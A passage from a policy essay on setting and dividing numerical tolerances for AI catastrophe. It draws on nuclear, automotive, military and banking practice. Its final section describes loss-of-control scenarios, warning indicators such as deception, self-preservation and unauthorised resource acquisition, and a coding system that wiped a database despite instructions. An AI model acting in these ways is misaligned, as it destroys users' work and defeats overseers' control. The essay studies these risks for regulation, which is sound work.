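Companies scored higher when the reviewers asked only for a description of the harm. Meta's description scored 75% because it listed the outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI quantified severity as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned AI because it considered those thresholds exploratory. Companies lost points for not stating a probability and for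 having no process for choosing one.

These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. SaferAI also wrote the standard that the reviewers applied and helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. But anyone can check whether a framework states an acceptable probability, so the central finding does not depend on fine scoring judgements.

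### How the estimates compare

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are far higher than most of the candidate limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds at 10%, 20% or sometimes much more. Such estimates often come without a time period or a definition of catastrophe, which makes them hard to compare with a tolerance.

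*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides more careful estimates from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. It covered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. Experts rated only risks within their expertise, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. For each risk they rated, experts distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

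"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The deaths threshold is much worse than the financial one. Even if a life were valued at only $1 million, a million deaths would amount to $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. Some experts may therefore have been thinking of financial losses while others were thinking of mass deaths.

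The experts answered for two scenarios. If governments and companies carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. If they also made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%:

- dangerous AI capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- concentration of power (11%)

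All 24 stayed above 5%. A tolerance limited to first-order effects would probably leave out much of the harm from unemployment and concentrated power, and perhaps some of the environmental harm.

The study did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding up the answers does not give it. Twenty-four risks of more than 5% each sum to over 120%, which is not a useful upper bound. If the averages are right, however, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 12%.

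There are good reasons to think the averages are too high. The experts study AI risk for a living, and many volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though they are for a far worse event, the death of 800 million people.

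A 12% chance over five years is about 2.5% a year. The experts' figure, which is for a single risk, is therefore 250 times the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths, the looser of the two limits described above. Their definition of catastrophe by deaths also begins at a million. If their estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be 25 times the limit.

The gap for extinction is wider. Koch reports Russell's view that the risk from AI is 10 million times too high, based on some chief executives' estimate of one in ten and a ceiling of 1 in 100 million. These figures aren't directly comparable if the ceiling is yearly and the estimate covers several decades. Spread evenly over 30 years, a 10% risk is about 0.35% a year, or 350,000 times the ceiling.

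### When the risk is already over the limit

The MIRI essay describes how refineries, an established industry, handle risks above their limit. They tolerate a moderately excessive risk for a while, monitoring it closely until they can fix it, but may close the plant for the worst risks. The engineer concludes that AI development passed the point for halting some time ago. That conclusion is hard to reject for someone who accepts both the tolerance and the risk estimates.

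Koessler and colleagues would not let a risk threshold alone decide whether a project goes ahead. They suggest that a company that exceeds one could instead have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the project, or carry out deeper tests with outside evaluators. This is sensible when an estimate is slightly over the limit and better evidence might bring it back under. It is harder to defend when the estimate is hundreds of times too high, since only an enormous error could then put the true risk within the limit.

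A tolerance also shows how large a reduction is necessary. In the Delphi study, practical mitigations cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from about 22% to 12%, a reduction of less than half. Meeting the British limit would take a further 250-fold cut. Modest improvements to existing safeguards would therefore not be enough on their own, though they may be well worth making.

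The MIRI engineer attempts a rough calculation of this kind for extinction. An international ban on superintelligence might reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research might reduce it by another factor of 10. Together, these measures would at best reduce a 5% risk to 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's ceiling. The factors are guesses, but writing them down lets other people dispute them. The engineer asks AI companies to publish their own estimates of residual risk, the risk that remains after all their safeguards.

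The gap also creates pressure to raise the tolerance. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches has been closer to 1 in 100. Astronauts know the risk and volunteer. People exposed to AI risk mostly have not agreed to it, so a developer cannot defend a high tolerance by pointing to spaceflight. A regulator could still decide that AI's benefits justify a higher limit. Koessler and colleagues think benefits should always be considered when defining a limit, but they note that guidance in other industries generally does not let benefits excuse a risk above the limit. If a regulator does raise the limit, it should do so openly and give its reasons, rather than quietly reinterpret the old limit after a model has failed to meet it.

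Dividing the tolerance among pathways cannot make up for an estimated risk that exceeds the total. If the total is 1% a year and one pathway alone has an estimated risk of 2.5%, no division of the 1% will cover that pathway until its risk falls to 1% or less.

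## Dividing the tolerance among pathways

Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year and has identified three pathways. It might divide the tolerance like this:

- biological misuse: 3 in 100,000 a year
- cyber misuse: 2 in 100,000 a year
- loss of control: 3 in 100,000 a year
- a reserve for pathways that nobody has identified: 2 in 100,000 a year

This division is only an illustration. Its parts add up to the whole tolerance of 10 in 100,000, so it satisfies the sum rule, but so would a division that gave loss of control 7 in 100,000 and the other two pathways 0.5 each. The regulator needs another rule to choose between them, and engineers and financial analysts have developed several.

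To compare the rules, suppose the reserve stays at 2 in 100,000, which leaves 8 in 100,000 for the three known pathways. Suppose also that their present risks are 40, 10 and 30 in 100,000 a year (also invented numbers). These add up to 80 in 100,000, so the combined risk has to fall to a tenth of its present level. In the formulas below, $A$ is the amount to divide, $n$ is the number of pathways, $r_i$ is the present risk of pathway $i$, and $b_i$ is its budget.

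### Equal shares

The simplest rule gives every pathway the same budget:

$$b_i = \frac{A}{n}$$

Dividing the tolerance equally gives each of the three pathways 2.67 in 100,000. Aviation regulators also used equal division for their 100 assumed failure conditions. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a US military handbook on reliability engineering, describes this rule as reasonable when designers know little beyond the number of subsystems. Its example is a communication system that needs its transmitter, receiver and coder all to work. For the system to work with a probability of 0.729, each part must work with a probability of 0.9, because $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

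Equal shares ignore how hard each goal is to reach, which the handbook calls a "prime weakness". In the AI example, the risk from biological misuse has to fall by a factor of 15, and the risk from cyber misuse by a factor of less than four. That difference comes entirely from the starting risks and the number of items on the list, and nothing about the two dangers justifies it.

### Shares in proportion to present risk

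Another rule requires the same proportional improvement everywhere:

$$b_i = A \times \frac{r_i}{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}$$

The budgets become 4, 1 and 3 in 100,000, a tenfold cut for each pathway. The handbook applies the rule to a system that may fail only 5 times per 1,000 hours but has three subsystems that fail 3, 1 and 4 times in that period. The subsystems get limits of 1.875, 0.625 and 2.5 failures per 1,000 hours.

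This makes sense for hardware, where a part's failure record is some guide to how reliable anyone can make it. A complicated radar, for example, will probably always fail more often than a switch. But the present risk of an AI pathway may reflect how little anyone has done to reduce it, and the rule then gives the most neglected pathway the largest budget. If developers let biological risk double to 80 in 100,000 before the regulator divides the tolerance, the budget for biological risk rises from 4 to 5.3, and the budgets for cyber misuse and loss of control each shrink by a third.

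The handbook also has a method that does not use the failure record. Engineers rate each subsystem from 1 to 10 on its intricacy, the immaturity of its technology, its operating time and the harshness of its environment, then multiply the four ratings. In the worked example, a guidance system gets nearly a third of the permitted failures because it is intricate and its technology is new. Someone could rate AI pathways similarly, for instance by how immature the safeguards are. The shares would then depend on the raters' judgement, and multiplying four ratings can turn modest disagreements into large ones.

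### The cheapest division

A regulator could also choose the division that meets the tolerance at the lowest cost. Messer (1970) took this approach for the US Army, allocating failure rates and repair times to a system's components so as to minimise cost while meeting a requirement for the whole system.

Suppose that cutting the risk of pathway $i$ by a factor of ten always costs $c_i$, whatever the starting level. Reaching the budget $b_i$ then costs $c_i \log_{10}(r_i / b_i)$, and the regulator wants to minimise

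$$\sum_i c_i \log_{10}\frac{r_i}{b_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i = A.$$

Raising a pathway's budget by a tiny amount saves money in proportion to $c_i / b_i$. If this ratio were higher for one pathway than for another, the regulator could save money by moving a little of the budget to the pathway with the higher ratio. The division is therefore cheapest when $c_i / b_i$ is the same for every pathway, which means that

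$$b_i = A \times \frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}.$$

The shares are proportional to the costs. Present risk drops out of the formula, because it changes the size of the bill but not where the next dollar does most good. (There is one exception. If a pathway's present risk is already below its calculated share, its budget is simply its present risk, and the regulator divides the rest among the other pathways.)

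Suppose a tenfold cut costs $2 billion for biological misuse, $1 billion for cyber misuse and $5 billion for loss of control. The cheapest budgets are then 2, 1 and 5 in 100,000. Here are the four divisions, with what each would cost to achieve:

| Division | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 3 | 2 | 3 | $7.9 billion |
| Equal shares | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | $8.2 billion |
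| In proportion to present risk | 4 | 1 | 3 | $8.0 billion |
| Cheapest | 2 | 1 | 5 | $7.5 billion |

(Budgets are per 100,000 a year, and the reserve is 2 in every row.)

The cheapest division saves less than 10% compared with equal shares, but it allows almost twice as much risk from loss of control. With these numbers, cost is a fairly weak reason to prefer it. The saving would be larger if the costs differed more.

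The cost rule gives the largest share of the tolerance to whichever danger is hardest to reduce. This is efficient if a catastrophe is equally bad whatever its cause, but it may be hard to defend to a public that fears loss of control most. The rule also requires cost figures that nobody has. For example, no one knows what a tenfold cut in the risk from loss of control would cost, or whether money alone could achieve it. Each further tenfold cut may well cost more than the last.

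Companies would also have a reason to exaggerate the costs in their own area, since reporting higher costs would get them a looser limit. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, a web page that compares risk budgets across industries, suggests addressing this kind of problem with outside verification, liability, or payments designed to make honest reporting worthwhile.

If every $c_i$ is the same, the cheapest division is equal shares, except for pathways already below their share. The military handbook assumes that improving any subsystem takes the same kind of effort, and its solution similarly brings the least reliable subsystems up to a common level and leaves the better ones alone. Equal shares are therefore a sensible default for a regulator who knows nothing about relative costs.

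In *Reliability Allocation in Nuclear Power Plants*, Bari, Cho and Papazoglou treated cost as one objective alongside several measures of risk, rather than looking for a single cheapest answer. Their method narrows the options to "non-inferior" solutions, which cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. *Methodology for allocating reliability and risk*, a related report from the same laboratory, leaves the choice among these solutions to a decision maker, who has to decide how much money a reduction in risk is worth. The report lists how to assess that person's preferences as an outstanding issue.

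### The same limit in every domain

Koessler and colleagues favour setting the same threshold for different risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They argue that this would lead companies to allocate safety resources consistently.

With a fixed total and a fixed list of domains, a common limit is equivalent to equal shares. The two differ when someone adds a domain. Under equal shares, every budget shrinks and the total stays the same. If the regulator keeps the common limit instead, the total grows. Three domains at 2.67 in 100,000 add up to about 8 in 100,000, but six add up to about 16, which exceeds the overall tolerance of 10. A common limit therefore needs a separate check on the total.

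Equal limits also don't guarantee that safety money goes where it does the most good. In the example, once every pathway is at 2.67 in 100,000, removing a little more risk from loss of control costs five times as much as removing the same amount from cyber misuse. A regulator could get the same total risk for less money by loosening the limit on loss of control and tightening the one on cyber misuse. Spending is efficient only when the next reduction in risk costs the same in every pathway. Koessler and colleagues themselves note that a company could allocate its resources consistently by estimating the risks, without setting any thresholds.

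A common limit is still easier to explain and apply than one that depends on disputed cost figures. Its main practical difficulty is deciding what counts as one domain.

### Euler allocation

Banks hold capital as a buffer against large losses on everything they own, and they want to know how much of it each business unit accounts for. The units' separate risks usually add up to more than the bank's total, because they rarely all lose money at once. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, sets out a solution named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler. If $X$ is the bank's total profit or loss, $X_i$ is the part from unit $i$, and $\rho$ is the measure of risk, the unit's contribution is the rate at which total risk rises as the unit grows slightly:

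$$\rho(X_i \mid X) = \left.\frac{d}{dh}\,\rho(X + hX_i)\right|_{h=0}$$

If we measure risk by standard deviation, a common measure of how widely results vary, two unrelated trading desks with standard deviations of 3 and 4 have a total risk of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Their Euler contributions are $9/5 = 1.8$ and $16/5 = 3.2$, which add up to 5. A more obvious method is to measure how much the total would fall without each desk, but that gives 1 and 2, which leaves 2 of the 5 unassigned.

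The contributions add up to the total only if the risk measure is smooth and scales with the portfolio, so that doubling every position doubles the risk. If the risk of combined portfolios also never exceeds the sum of their separate risks, no unit's contribution exceeds its risk on its own. Tasche's main argument for the method is that, with Euler contributions, slightly expanding a unit always improves the bank's return if the unit earns a better return on its allocated capital than the bank does overall. No other contributions guarantee this. Critics have objected that the method fits badly with the decentralised way large institutions manage risk, and some doubt that insurers need to allocate capital at all.

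The Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation* proposes using the method for AI. In its example, the board of an AI research organisation accepts $10 million of expected harm a year and assigns $4 million to research, $4 million to engineering and $2 million to operations. Half of engineering's share goes to code generation, where it is split among four components, including $800,000 for the code generator and $300,000 for human approval. The amounts add up, but the example doesn't calculate any of them from marginal risks. The page acknowledges that AI still lacks suitable risk measures and gives the example of Anthropic's safety levels, which are tiers rather than a smooth scale.

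The probability of catastrophe cannot fill that gap, because it doesn't scale as Euler's theorem requires. If every possible catastrophe became twice as deadly, the probability that one occurs would stay the same. Expected harm does scale, but it makes the theorem unnecessary because each pathway contributes its own expected harm. Reducing those contributions by the same factor to fit a tolerance gives each pathway a share proportional to its present risk, so the most neglected pathway again gets the largest budget.

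Value at risk, the measure banks use most, is particularly unsuitable for rare disasters. A bank's 99% value at risk is the loss it will exceed only 1% of the time. Suppose two independent pathways each have a 0.6% yearly chance of catastrophe. At the 99% level, each has a value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 1.2%, so their combined value at risk is the full size of the catastrophe. *Some properties of Euler capital allocation* (2024) notes that many authors prefer expected shortfall, roughly the average loss in the worst cases, partly because the figure for a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the figures for its parts.

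Even expected shortfall can produce negative shares, which would be odd for AI. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) points out that a portfolio may receive a negative share if it hedges another. A bank can reward a desk whose gains offset other losses, but a catastrophe on one pathway does not undo a catastrophe on another.

The larger difficulty is that Euler contributions measure how much each part adds to the total now, whereas a regulator must decide how much each pathway may add in future. Financial managers who make such decisions choose the portions themselves. Asimit, Chong and colleagues call this risk budgeting, and describe its most common version, risk parity, as giving every part the same contribution. Finance therefore offers a better method than engineering for measuring shares, but not for choosing them.

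### How the list of pathways changes the answer

Equal shares depend heavily on how the regulator groups the dangers. If it splits biological misuse into viruses and bacteria, each of the four resulting pathways gets 2 in 100,000. The total for biology rises from 2.67 to 4, and the budget for loss of control falls from 2.67 to 2, although the dangers haven't changed. If the regulator instead merges biological and cyber misuse into one category, the total for misuse falls from 5.33 to 4, and the budget for loss of control rises from 2.67 to 4.

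Published lists of AI risks differ in this way. Chin describes the categories in the literature as "fairly subjective" and chooses six: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (as one category), cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Equal shares would give loss of control a third of the budget and all four kinds of weapon together a sixth. If each kind of weapon had its own category, there would be nine categories, and weapons would get four ninths and loss of control two ninths. The EU's Code of Practice, as Chin summarises it, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, so equal shares would give it a quarter. None of these lists was meant for dividing a budget, and anyone who gave equal shares to the categories in one would unknowingly let the way it groups risks determine how much of the budget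 each risk gets.

Setting shares in proportion to present risk avoids this problem, because the risks of viruses and bacteria add up to the risk of biological misuse, provided the two parts don't overlap. The cost rule avoids it only if the costs add up too. Suppose the same safeguards reduce the risk from both viruses and bacteria, and an analyst counts their full $2 billion cost in each category. The cost counted for biology then doubles to $4 billion, and biology's share of the tolerance rises from 2 to 3.2 in 100,000.

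Safeguards that work across several pathways pose a more general problem for the cost rule. Better protection against model theft could reduce both biological and cyber misuse, so the cost of reducing one risk can't be separated from the cost of reducing the other. A regulator would first have to find the cheapest combination of safeguards that meets the overall tolerance, then set each pathway's budget to the risk that remains on it.

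Pathways can also overlap. Suppose an AI system escapes its operators' control, breaks into a laboratory's computers and uses them to make a pathogen. This could count as loss of control, cyber misuse or a biological attack. If analysts count the same 1 in 100,000 a year of this risk in both the biological and loss-of-control figures, budgets that add up to 8 in 100,000 limit the true total to 7 in 100,000.

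Double counting makes the total risk look too high, which is safe but wastes some of the tolerance. The regulator can prevent it with a rule such as "count each catastrophe under the first event in its chain", which would put the escaped system under loss of control alone. But the biology team may then exclude the scenario without the loss-of-control team adding it. Such a gap would make the total look too low, so a regulator unsure of the boundaries should prefer some overlap.

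Pathways can be dependent without overlapping. Two distinct catastrophes may tend to happen together, for instance because criminals steal one model and use it for both a biological and a cyber attack. The sum rule still holds, but the bound becomes loose. With budgets of 3, 2 and 3 in 100,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 3 in 100,000 instead of 8.

A regulator who knew this could allow larger budgets without exceeding the tolerance. But proving it would take a reliable model of how the pathways are connected, and an analyst who overstated the connection would set the budgets too high. Even with a reliable model, the regulator would have a reason to keep the budgets smaller, because several catastrophes in one year are probably worse than one, and a limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe doesn't account for how many happen.

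### The quantitative risk norm for automated driving

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) sets out a fuller scheme for self-driving cars. It is meant to replace the usual method in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, in which engineers list possible faults and the driving situations where they would be dangerous. A self-driving car can meet a practically endless variety of situations, and its own decisions affect which ones. A car that drives cautiously, for example, will seldom need to brake hard.

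Their scheme has two levels. At the top are consequence classes, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, each with the highest frequency that society will accept. The classes can also include lesser consequences, such as frightening a pedestrian. Below them are incident types, such as hitting a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h. Each incident type gets its own maximum frequency, which becomes a safety goal for the designers. If $f_{j,k}$ is the frequency with which incident type $k$ leads to consequence $j$, and $F_j$ is the limit for that consequence, then

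$$\sum_k f_{j,k} < F_j \quad \text{for every consequence class } j.$$

One incident type can count against several budgets. In a made-up example from Warg and colleagues, 70% of low-speed collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the designers allow ten such collisions per 100 million hours, these count as seven light injuries and three moderate ones. If all the incident types together exceed the limit for either severity, the designers have to lower the permitted frequency of some of them.

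Warg and colleagues want the incident types to cover every possible incident without overlapping. They can do this because they classify incidents by what happens, such as what the car hits and at what speed, not by cause. A crash then counts against the same budget whether a sensor, a software error or a broken part caused it.

The same scheme could help with AI pathways that lead to harms of different sizes. A biological attack might kill one million people or 100 million, and a single pathway budget would treat the two alike. With a budget for each level of severity, the regulator could set a much lower limit for the larger attack. Classifying by outcome is harder to apply to AI. A regulator could complete the list with an "other catastrophes" category, but nobody could design a test for it. Estimating how often an incident leads to each consequence is also much easier for cars, because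 engineers have national databases of traffic injuries.

The risk norm has no formula for dividing the budget, and Warg and colleagues also leave the overall limits open. But they rule out some divisions on ethical grounds. For example, they think it would hardly be acceptable if self-driving cars killed far fewer people than human drivers do but killed only children, who were harder to avoid. None of the formulas above excludes an equivalent for AI, such as a division that leaves almost all the remaining risk on one country, so a regulator would have to add a separate constraint against it.

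Warg and colleagues also criticise qualitative safety ratings. Under ISO 26262, thousands of software components can each carry the rating of the safety goal they serve, even though their chances of failure add up. A company could make the same mistake by rating every AI pathway "low risk" and concluding that the total risk was low.

Later work turns the norm into requirements that designers can test. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses Swedish injury data to set an acceptable average time between accidents, then combines it with how often a car meets a pedestrian. For example, if the norm allows one collision per million hours and the car meets a pedestrian every ten hours, it may hit at most one in every 100,000 pedestrians it meets.

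*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) assigns a scenario a fraction of the overall acceptable risk and calculates the highest failure rate that fits within that fraction. Some scenarios need no safeguard. The framework's example is a tree falling onto a German motorway, which it estimates would endanger a car about six times in a billion hours. The designers accept that risk and count it towards the total. A regulator could treat a very unlikely AI pathway the same way, although it would have far less evidence that the pathway was unlikely.

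### Which AI proposals contain a rule

Few AI proposals explain how to divide a total risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues leave the shares to expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues offer the principle of a common level but no formula for deriving that level from a total. Delegation Risk Framework names a formula but provides no risk measure to use in it. Chin maps pathways without assigning them budgets.

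*CENTRY* does include a precise rule, but for dividing something else. It takes the budgets for datasets, hardware and models as given and divides $\delta$, the greatest acceptable probability that any component exceeds its budget at any of the next $T$ time steps. Each component gets a share of $\delta$ at each step, and the shares add up to no more than $\delta$. If the chance of every single violation stays within its share, then by the sum rule all three components stay within budget the whole time with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. The simplest choice is equal shares:

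$$\delta_{j,k} = \frac{\delta}{3T}$$

where $j$ is the component and $k$ the time step. Suppose an operator accepts a 1% chance of any violation over a year of daily checks. Each component's share on each day is $0.01 / (3 \times 365)$, or about 9 in a million.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The method's estimates must not understate the true chance of a violation by more than a known margin, and the operator has to subtract that margin from every share. In the example, the margin must therefore be smaller than 9 in a million, and it would have to be smaller still over a longer period. The operator must also always have a permitted action, such as switching to a safer model or requiring human approval, that can keep the estimated chance low. Extending the guarantee to the system's total risk also requires assuming that interactions between the components add no more than a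 fixed amount to the sum of their separate risks. The paper acknowledges that operators would have to establish the calibration and the available actions for each deployment, and that they may need to estimate the effect of interactions explicitly in complex systems.

The paper describes equal shares as easy to use but not necessarily efficient. They are probably very inefficient here, because the method assumes that component risks change slowly. A model that is over its budget on Monday will probably still be over it on Tuesday, and the sum counts the same problem again each day. An operator who understood how the risks persist could allow each day a larger share and still meet the 1% limit.

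## Setting a limit on an intermediate state

A pathway budget of 3 in 100,000 a year allows about one catastrophe every 33,000 years, a rate too low to check against experience. Nuclear regulators had a similar problem with deaths from reactor accidents, so they set figures for events that come earlier and happen more often, such as serious damage to the reactor core. A regulator could do the same for loss of control over AI by limiting how often some intermediate state may occur.

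### From the risk of death back to the reactor core

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces their history. The goals state in words that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and two numerical objectives make this more precise:

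- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these into 5 in 10 million a year for early death and 2 in a million a year for cancer. The figures imply background risks of about 1 in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 a year for fatal cancer.

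The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought it impractical to rely on the health objectives alone for routine decisions about individual plants. To calculate deaths, an analyst has to model the surroundings as well as the reactor, including who lives nearby and how quickly they could leave. Estimates of an accident's consequences are also especially uncertain.

The NRC therefore uses two intermediate states as stand-ins. One is core damage, in which a reactor loses its cooling and the fuel overheats. The other is a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes the sealed structure around the reactor (the containment) before people nearby have evacuated. The figures are per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

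| Event | Highest frequency per reactor-year | Implied chance, given the event in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| Early death of an average person within a mile | 1 in 2 million | 5% |

The 10% is also a separate target. In 1987 the advisory committee recommended that a core melt have less than a one-in-ten chance of causing a large release, and in 1990 the Commission accepted a one-in-ten target for the next generation of designs.

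The release figure is strict enough if an average person within a mile has at most a 5% chance of dying soon after a large early release. The 5% is the early-death objective divided by the release figure. For cancer, the same division gives a limit of 2% on the chance that core damage causes fatal cancer in an average person within ten miles. NRC staff based the release figure of 1 in 100,000 on existing risk studies of plants, as the value needed to meet the early-death objective without being unduly strict. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, describes the stand-ins as leaving some margin to the safety goals.

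An analyst can then end the calculation at the release, without estimating the deaths that would follow. For example, the NRC's *An Approach for Estimating the Frequencies of Various Containment Failure Modes* uses the frequency of large early releases as its measure of the risk of early death.

### Where the figures came from

The core damage figure is older than the final safety goals, although the table makes it look as though the figures were worked out from the bottom row upwards. The advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 as a goal for large-scale fuel melt in 1980. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the frequency was much lower, given sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures. It therefore proposed a separate limit on releases after the fuel had melted.

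An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed the same figure in 1981 for a different reason. It wanted accidents as serious as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once every few decades across all the reactors it expected. The figure thus partly reflects what engineers could demonstrate and how many accidents the industry thought tolerable. In 1993 the advisory committee judged that the core damage figure and the one-in-ten containment target together could adequately stand in for the health objectives. It added that having both would help prevent a plant from pairing excellent core protection with weak containment.

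Another stand-in, a limit on the frequency of large releases, failed. The 1986 policy proposed that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". After years of work, NRC staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop in 1993. The advisory committee had warned about this danger in its guidelines, under which a subordinate goal should be simpler than the goal above it but not so conservative that it amounts to a new policy.

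The stand-ins also protect only against the harm they represent. The safety goals include no figure for land contamination, although NRC staff wrote in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown contamination could have a major impact on society. An AI limit based on deaths might similarly allow too much economic or political damage.

"Limit" is a slightly strong word for these figures, since the NRC has told its staff that its policy is to treat safety goals as "goals" and not limits. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, explains that the agency has used risk figures to inform its decisions without making them formal requirements. When staff proposed that new kinds of reactor be required to meet the health objectives to get a licence, the commissioners rejected this, though the draft rule still required applicants to propose and meet some overall measure of risk.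 If a regulator made an AI company's permission to operate depend on a limit for an intermediate state, it would be relying on that limit more heavily than the NRC has relied on its figures for core damage, and with much weaker evidence.

### What makes a good intermediate state

Core damage works as a stand-in largely because so many accidents pass through it. A broken pipe, a power failure and an operator's mistake can all lead to a large release, but they generally have to damage the core first. The regulator can limit core damage without giving each cause its own budget, and the limit even covers causes that nobody has listed, provided they damage the core. Accidents with spent fuel stored outside the reactor bypass this state and need separate treatment. In general, if $f$ is the frequency of the state and $p$ is the conditional probability of catastrophe, then

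$$\text{pathway risk} = f \times p + \text{risk that bypasses the state}.$$

People also have to be able to observe the state or estimate its frequency. Serious core damage is hard to miss, and a country with 100 reactors that each exactly met the benchmark would average one case a century. Even at that rate, experience could show that an estimate was badly wrong.

Setting a limit on an intermediate state requires a bound on the conditional probability of catastrophe given that state, because the permitted frequency is the budget divided by that probability. With a budget of 3 in 100,000 a year, a conditional probability of 0.1% would allow the state once every 33 years, and one of 50% would allow it about once every 17,000 years. A regulator who knows only that the probability is between those two values has no usable limit.

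It also has to be stable. For a given reactor, engineers can study how well the containment would hold, and the answer changes little from year to year, though it can differ greatly between technologies. White notes that experience with large light-water reactors, the standard American type, may have limited relevance to new designs. The Commission accepted in 1990 that different classes of reactor might need different subsidiary figures because they contain accidents in different ways.

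### Candidate states for loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research distinguish three degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, 12 of which were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. They sorted outcomes by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop.

**Deviation** covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of national risks. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing, which would presumably count as a deviation. Such events are easy to find, but almost none of them will lead to a catastrophe, and nobody knows how small the fraction is. The budget would allow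 30 deviations a year if the fraction were one in a million, and 30,000 if it were one in a billion.

**Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Whether it counts as an intermediate state depends on the definition of catastrophe. Every event above the $1.4 billion boundary would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53, but many would be intermediate under a definition of several million deaths. The category is also very broad, ranging from a costly infrastructure failure to disasters just short of extinction, so the chance of something worse following must vary enormously within it.

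Stix and colleagues make this harder to resolve by using the same estimate of economic damage to measure both the severity and the persistence of their scenarios. That estimate cannot distinguish an expensive accident that ended quickly from a cheaper one that nobody could stop, although the second may be a much better warning of catastrophe. They acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect measure and invite others to improve on it.

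**Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. It is the catastrophe itself, so the pathway budget applies to it directly.

Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, where the system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Catastrophic pathways pass through this state almost by definition. But society would probably enter it once and stay there, so a limit on how often society enters it would be of little use. The regulator would instead have to limit the yearly chance that a trigger leads to catastrophe, which is the same as the original pathway budget.

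Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose a set of warning levels for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The levels are based on seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources:

- Level 0: no indicators observed anywhere.
- Level 1: signs only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
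- Level 3: consistent patterns across different deployments.
- Level 4: widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- Level 5: controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and large-scale harm with few options for containing it.

These levels could help officials decide when to pay closer attention, but most of them are ongoing conditions rather than events a regulator can count. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared in both experiments and production, which puts the world at level 2 or above. The lower levels also depend on how much testing researchers do, since more testing finds more signs. By level 5, much of the harm has already happened. Level 4 is the most promising because people could count single cases with three indicators, but there is no estimate of how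 often such a case would end in catastrophe.

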